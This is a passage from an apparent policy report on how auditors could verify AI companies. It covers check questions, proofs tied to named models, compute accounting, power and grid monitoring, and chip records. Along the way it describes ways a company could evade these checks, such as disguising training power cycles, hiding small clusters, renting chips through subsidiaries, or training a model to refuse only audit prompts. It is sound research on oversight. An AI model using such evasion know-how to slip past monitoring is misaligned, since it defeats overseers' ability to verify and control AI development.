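| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The method often nearly doubled the chance of detection, but this depends on the assumption that the company would remove the gap completely. The researchers assumed this because, in all seven cases, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the acceptable gap, so no number of changes could satisfy the formula. Removing the whole gap takes twice as many changes as removing half, and the set was twice as large, so the company had to change four times as many answers, or twice the share of the set. A company willing to risk failing the audit could change fewer.

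The Twitter result shows that the method helps little when one group is small. The smaller group made up 8% of the posts and the gap was 0.008, so changing 26 of the 36,450 answers was enough to remove the gap. Godinot and colleagues suggest including more questions about small groups.

The company also sees all 2,000 questions, though it doesn't know which ones count. This is acceptable for a discrimination audit if the questions represent the model's real work. It is a more serious problem for a safety test, because a company could train a language model to refuse just those 2,000 requests. Running the model on encrypted questions would prevent this, but Godinot and colleagues consider that too slow and restrictive for now.

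Check questions are harder to use with language models. A lender's model gives the same yes or no every time, so a changed answer stands out. A language model may word its answer differently each time, and the auditor would need to decide whether a different answer is suspicious. It would be easier to check only whether the model complied with a request, though a model may sometimes comply and sometimes refuse the same one.

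### Proofs about named models

These methods link a result to a model that the company has named, but don't show whether it has named all its models. The company with twelve versions could publish fingerprints for three, run those three on attested chips, and provide a proof for every answer they give. The auditor could then be almost certain that customers of those three get the models that passed the tests. But the company could still run its internal coding agent on other chips, where nobody had asked for a fingerprint or a proof. To find the agent, an auditor would have to monitor the company's data centres as a whole.

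## Can an auditor find a model or training run that was never declared?

An auditor could plausibly find a very large undeclared training run, but it would be much harder to find a small run or a modified copy of a model the company already has. The main method is compute accounting, which means checking whether the declared work explains all the computing the company's chips did. No published audit appears to have done this for a whole frontier company.

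### Drawing up the budget

The auditor starts by counting the company's chips. Purchase records, chip suppliers' sales and cloud providers' bills should all show the same total. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the data that cloud providers already collect for billing and fraud detection cover the main things a monitor would need.

An auditor can also compare the number of chips a site declares with the electricity it draws. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 26 kilowatts, including their servers and cooling, or about 1.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw about 160 megawatts. If a site declares that many but draws 200 megawatts, the extra 40 megawatts could power 25,000 undeclared chips.

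The auditor then measures how hard the chips worked, subtracts the declared work and investigates what is left. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed, a figure known as their utilisation. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The budget might look like this:

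| Item | Operations |
|---|---|
| Total from the company's chips | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Declared training runs | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Declared experiments and failed runs | 0.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Declared inference (running finished models to answer requests) | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Unexplained | 0.3 × 10²⁶ |

The unexplained part could be idle chips, failed runs that nobody logged, or a hidden model. The auditor can ask the company to explain it, inspect particular groups of chips, and insist on closer monitoring if the explanation isn't convincing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, suggests tougher steps for governments checking a treaty, such as demanding that the chips stop running for a while.

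### How accurate the budget has to be

If the auditor's total could be wrong by 5%, an undeclared run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations could go unnoticed. So the auditor could rule out a hidden run above the threshold in California's law, 10²⁶ operations, but not one above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The accuracy an auditor needs depends on how many chips the company has:

| Chips | Operations in 90 days | Error that could hide a run of 10²⁵ | Error that could hide a run of 10²⁶ |
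|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 32% | Run too large for these chips |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 0.32% | 3.2% |

An auditor could divide a million chips into 100 clusters and check each one separately. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations in a single cluster would take up a third of its capacity, which would be obvious. If the company spread the run evenly over all 100 clusters, it would take up only 0.3% of each. Suppose the auditor's estimate of each cluster's use has a 5% error. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when the auditor adds the clusters together, leaving an overall error of 0.5% (5% ÷ √100). That is still slightly larger than the run's 0.3% share, so the auditor couldn't rule the run out.

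An error that affects every cluster in the same way doesn't cancel out, and the utilisation figure could easily contain one. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software, and that about 50% is common in training. If the auditor assumes 40% but the company's engineers have reached 50%, the company can do 3.1 × 10²⁶ declared operations in 80% of the time the auditor expects. It can then use the remaining time for 7.8 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations, and the budget would still appear to balance exactly.

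The auditor could assume 50% to be safe. But an honest company that manages only 40% would then seem to have 43 million chip-hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a company technical help to become more efficient, though it might not want that help from its auditor.

Power meters offer two other ways to measure use. The auditor can estimate the number of operations from the energy used, although a chip's efficiency depends on the type of calculation, how often it uses its memory, and its temperature. The auditor can also try to match each pattern of power use to a declared job, and investigate any pattern that doesn't match one. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also measure the power used by cooling and other equipment. Metering every chip would be more precise but might require new server designs.

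A patient company could also use a small error for a long time. If it hid 5% of the work of 100,000 chips, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months. But Parshall calculates that, at the current pace of progress, no run longer than about four and a half months is commercially worth starting, because a later one with better chips and methods would overtake it. In that time, the company could hide about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

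### Did the declared work really take that much?

A company could also hide undeclared work by overstating how much computing its declared work used. If it says that a training run took 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations when it took only 1.4 × 10²⁶, it can use the other 2 × 10²⁵ for undeclared work and its total will still add up. The auditor therefore needs evidence of how much computing each declared run used.

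*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how an auditor can check a training run by rerunning parts of it. The company keeps its training data, settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, trains from the earlier checkpoint on the same data, and compares the result with the later one. If the two are close, the company probably did that part of the training as described.

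Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any method that convinces an outsider which data produced a model. They had the company commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, so that it couldn't choose them later to suit a forged record. A model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen, so an auditor can also check the record by testing whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the documents it had supposedly just trained on. In their experiments, the procedures caught every attack that researchers had devised against earlier methods.

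Auditors can save computing by rerunning only a random sample of a training run's intervals. Suppose a company declares a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 10,000 intervals, but faked one interval in eight, so the real run used 1.4 × 10²⁶. An auditor who reran 30 intervals at random would have a 98% chance of picking at least one fake. Those reruns would take 0.3% of the computing in the declared run, or about two weeks on 1,000 chips. But the company would need to store all 10,000 checkpoints, which would take up at least 8 million gigabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

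Known weaknesses include records that combine pieces of different runs. Some reinforcement learning is also hard to verify, because the model generates its own data as it trains and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. Researchers are still working on the problem. For example, the subtitle of *Training Witnesses* (2026) gives its goal as "trusting the training without trusting the trainer".

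Even a perfect proof of training can't reveal a run that the company hasn't declared. It does help an auditor find one, because it stops the company from explaining away the hidden run's computing power by reporting training that never happened.

### Records from the chips themselves

Attestation can confirm that a particular chip runs an audited model. An auditor could use it to find undeclared work only if every chip reported everything it ran and the company could not turn off or delete the reports.

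Baker and colleagues outline how an auditor might use chip records to find undeclared training runs. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the record, and the auditor could compare the logs with the company's declaration. If 5,000 chips produced no records for three weeks, the auditor would know to ask about those chips. Developers have already published a limited version of these signed records.

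The company could attack its own chips, as it could when attesting a single model. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Evidence from existing chips might still expose a company that keeps bad records, but it is weak against one willing to tamper with the chips.

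### Watching from outside the chips

Outside devices avoid some of these problems because an auditor can add them to existing data centres and choose who makes them. One kind is a network tap, which copies a random sample of the data passing between servers. The auditor then checks whether the sample fits the declared jobs. Capturing all the traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in a data centre. The tap is also useless if the traffic is encrypted and the company won't share the key.

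Limiting the network could also restrict what the chips can do. Large training runs usually need fast connections, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits on how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. A company that used a data centre only for inference might accept such a limit more readily than it would accept a device that copies its traffic.

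Power meters reveal fewer of the company's secrets. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to detect the cycle from a meter at the edge of the facility. Because the rhythm drifts when chips overheat or slow down, they used a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

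With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that no one had tried to hide in five minutes, with false alarms 1% of the time. Testing every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day, so it is better to combine readings over a longer period.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to hide the training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, which hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

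In small-scale tests, an operator who hid a run this way also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. A run that would normally take 10²⁵ operations would then take 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²⁵. With 100,000 chips and a 5% error, compute accounting would miss the ordinary run but could catch the disguised one. The two methods are therefore more useful together than alone.

These results come from simulated power data, and data from real data centres may be messier. The method detects a regular cycle, so other computing jobs with a similar cycle also trigger it. It is also designed for a facility that says it mainly does inference. If the company openly trains models in the same building, signs of training don't show that a run was undeclared. An auditor would therefore want the company to keep its main training and inference in separate buildings, each with its own meter.

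### Chips in undeclared places

Everything so far depends on the auditor knowing where the chips are. A large undeclared data centre is hard to hide. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to conceal one that size.

An operator could instead divide a training run among many small clusters. Parshall considers clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would let anyone run without registering them. Each uses as much electricity as about 20 American homes, and uses it day and night, whereas most businesses use less when they close. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least twice as much power as such a cluster, only six used power that steadily.

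The operator could hide each cluster behind the electricity meter of a larger business. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to do this without the extra load being obvious. Parshall calculated how many random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years:

| Size of hidden run | Clusters of 16 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
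| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

A larger run is easier to find because it needs more sites. The table assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the cluster, and it leaves out sites that generate their own electricity off the grid. Under less favourable assumptions about where operators hide clusters, finding a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 40,000 inspections a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety regulator carries out about 30,000 a year.

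Electricity theft in British Columbia provides some evidence that grid records can reveal loads this small. Cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared readings from different parts of its network to locate the theft and eventually reduced it by more than 80%.

A private auditor can't read every American business's electricity meter or demand to search its premises, so governments would have to do this kind of monitoring. It is also more relevant to a treaty that bans large training runs than to an ordinary audit. A frontier company that wanted to hide a run would probably find it easier to rent chips than to get 131 businesses to keep the run secret.

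### Covering every route

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks: accounting for everything the known chips did, and making sure there are no unknown chips. A company that wants to cheat will hide its work wherever detection is less likely. If an auditor has a 95% chance of detecting hidden work on known chips but only a 10% chance of finding unknown chips, the company will use unknown chips, and the auditor will have about a 10% chance of catching it.

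They propose six layers of verification to avoid relying on one method: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each should eventually be able to do both tasks alone, so a company would have to defeat all six.

Private auditors have fewer options than governments. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that a government can use with little or no cooperation, such as satellite images, from those that need the other side's permission. An auditor working under contract depends mostly on permission.

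Staff may be the most useful source in the short term, because talking to them requires no new technology. Large projects also involve many people who might reveal an undeclared model or training run. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. However, Baker and colleagues expect that AI may reduce the number of people needed.

### Small changes and rented chips

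Compute accounting is nearly useless for finding a modified copy of an existing model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The company's 100,000 chips could do that in six seconds, and the auditor would have to measure the company's total compute use to about one part in a million to detect it.

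An undeclared copy of a model could be a harmless customer variant or a version trained to ignore its safeguards. Some dangerous actions involve no model training. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of disabling a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Using the model also takes computing power, but often too little to notice. Suppose 1,000 engineers each use an undeclared coding agent for 10 million tokens a day. At two operations per parameter for each token, this comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, or about 0.2% of the budget. Inference often uses chips less efficiently than training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the agent would take about 2% of the chips' time. An auditor would be more likely to find it by checking a random sample of log entries or asking the engineers what they use.

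A company could hide even a large training run by using rented chips. About 3,200 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $14 million, or 0.07% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion. The auditor could ask cloud providers what the company rented, but a foreign subsidiary or a business partner could rent the chips instead, and the payment would be missing from the records the auditor sees. A treaty would have the same gap unless every country with many chips joined it.

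The auditor also has to trust the monitoring equipment. A company could run an unmetered cable to some of its chips or power them from a backup generator. Baker and colleagues suggest sealed cases that show signs of tampering, security cameras and random inspections. The company also has reason to distrust the equipment, since a network tap could contain hidden spying equipment. Both sides could agree on a simple public design, inspect the devices together and keep them off the internet.

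### Will these methods be ready in time?

Most of the methods exist only as research or small trials:

| Method | What the auditor has to assume | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, cloud and power records | The records are genuine and cover all the chips | Available now |
| Rerunning samples of training | The company kept the checkpoints and data | Limited experiments |
| Signed logs from every chip | The company can't break the chips' security | Limited versions exist |
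| Network taps | The auditor can read the traffic | Early pilot |
| Power meters at data centres | There is no unmetered power, and training has a regular cycle | Tested on simulated data |
| Grid monitoring | The chips use grid power, and the government can get the data | Utilities already find similar loads |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects from 2026. Amodo, a British engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning samples of work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including failures. Both projects are useful, but a method that works on one rack may not work on 100,000 chips.

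Estimates of when the technology could be ready vary. Brundage and colleagues' date of early 2027 for AAL-3 depends on compute accounting being good enough by then to find major undeclared runs. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate is for governments that want to keep military secrets from one another, which is harder than auditing a company that cooperates.

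Five years may be too long. Parshall uses a figure of threefold a year for the current improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, or 0.13% of the computing budget for 100,000 chips. Companies would also have more and faster chips, so the hidden run would be an even smaller share of the total. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody could prevent such runs indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while people prepare defences against what those models can do.

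People inside the companies also think the tools are missing. In an open letter in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (Milton, 2026) estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on the technology and that total spending so far is below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo and acknowledges a commercial interest in more funding. But if the estimate is even roughly right, early 2027 looks too optimistic for AAL-3.

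An auditor can start before all of this is in place by comparing purchase records, cloud bills, electricity use and job logs, which requires no new technology. At a company with 100,000 chips, even a compute budget with a 30% error could reveal an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in a 90-day period, provided the company hadn't falsified the records or used chips that don't appear in them.
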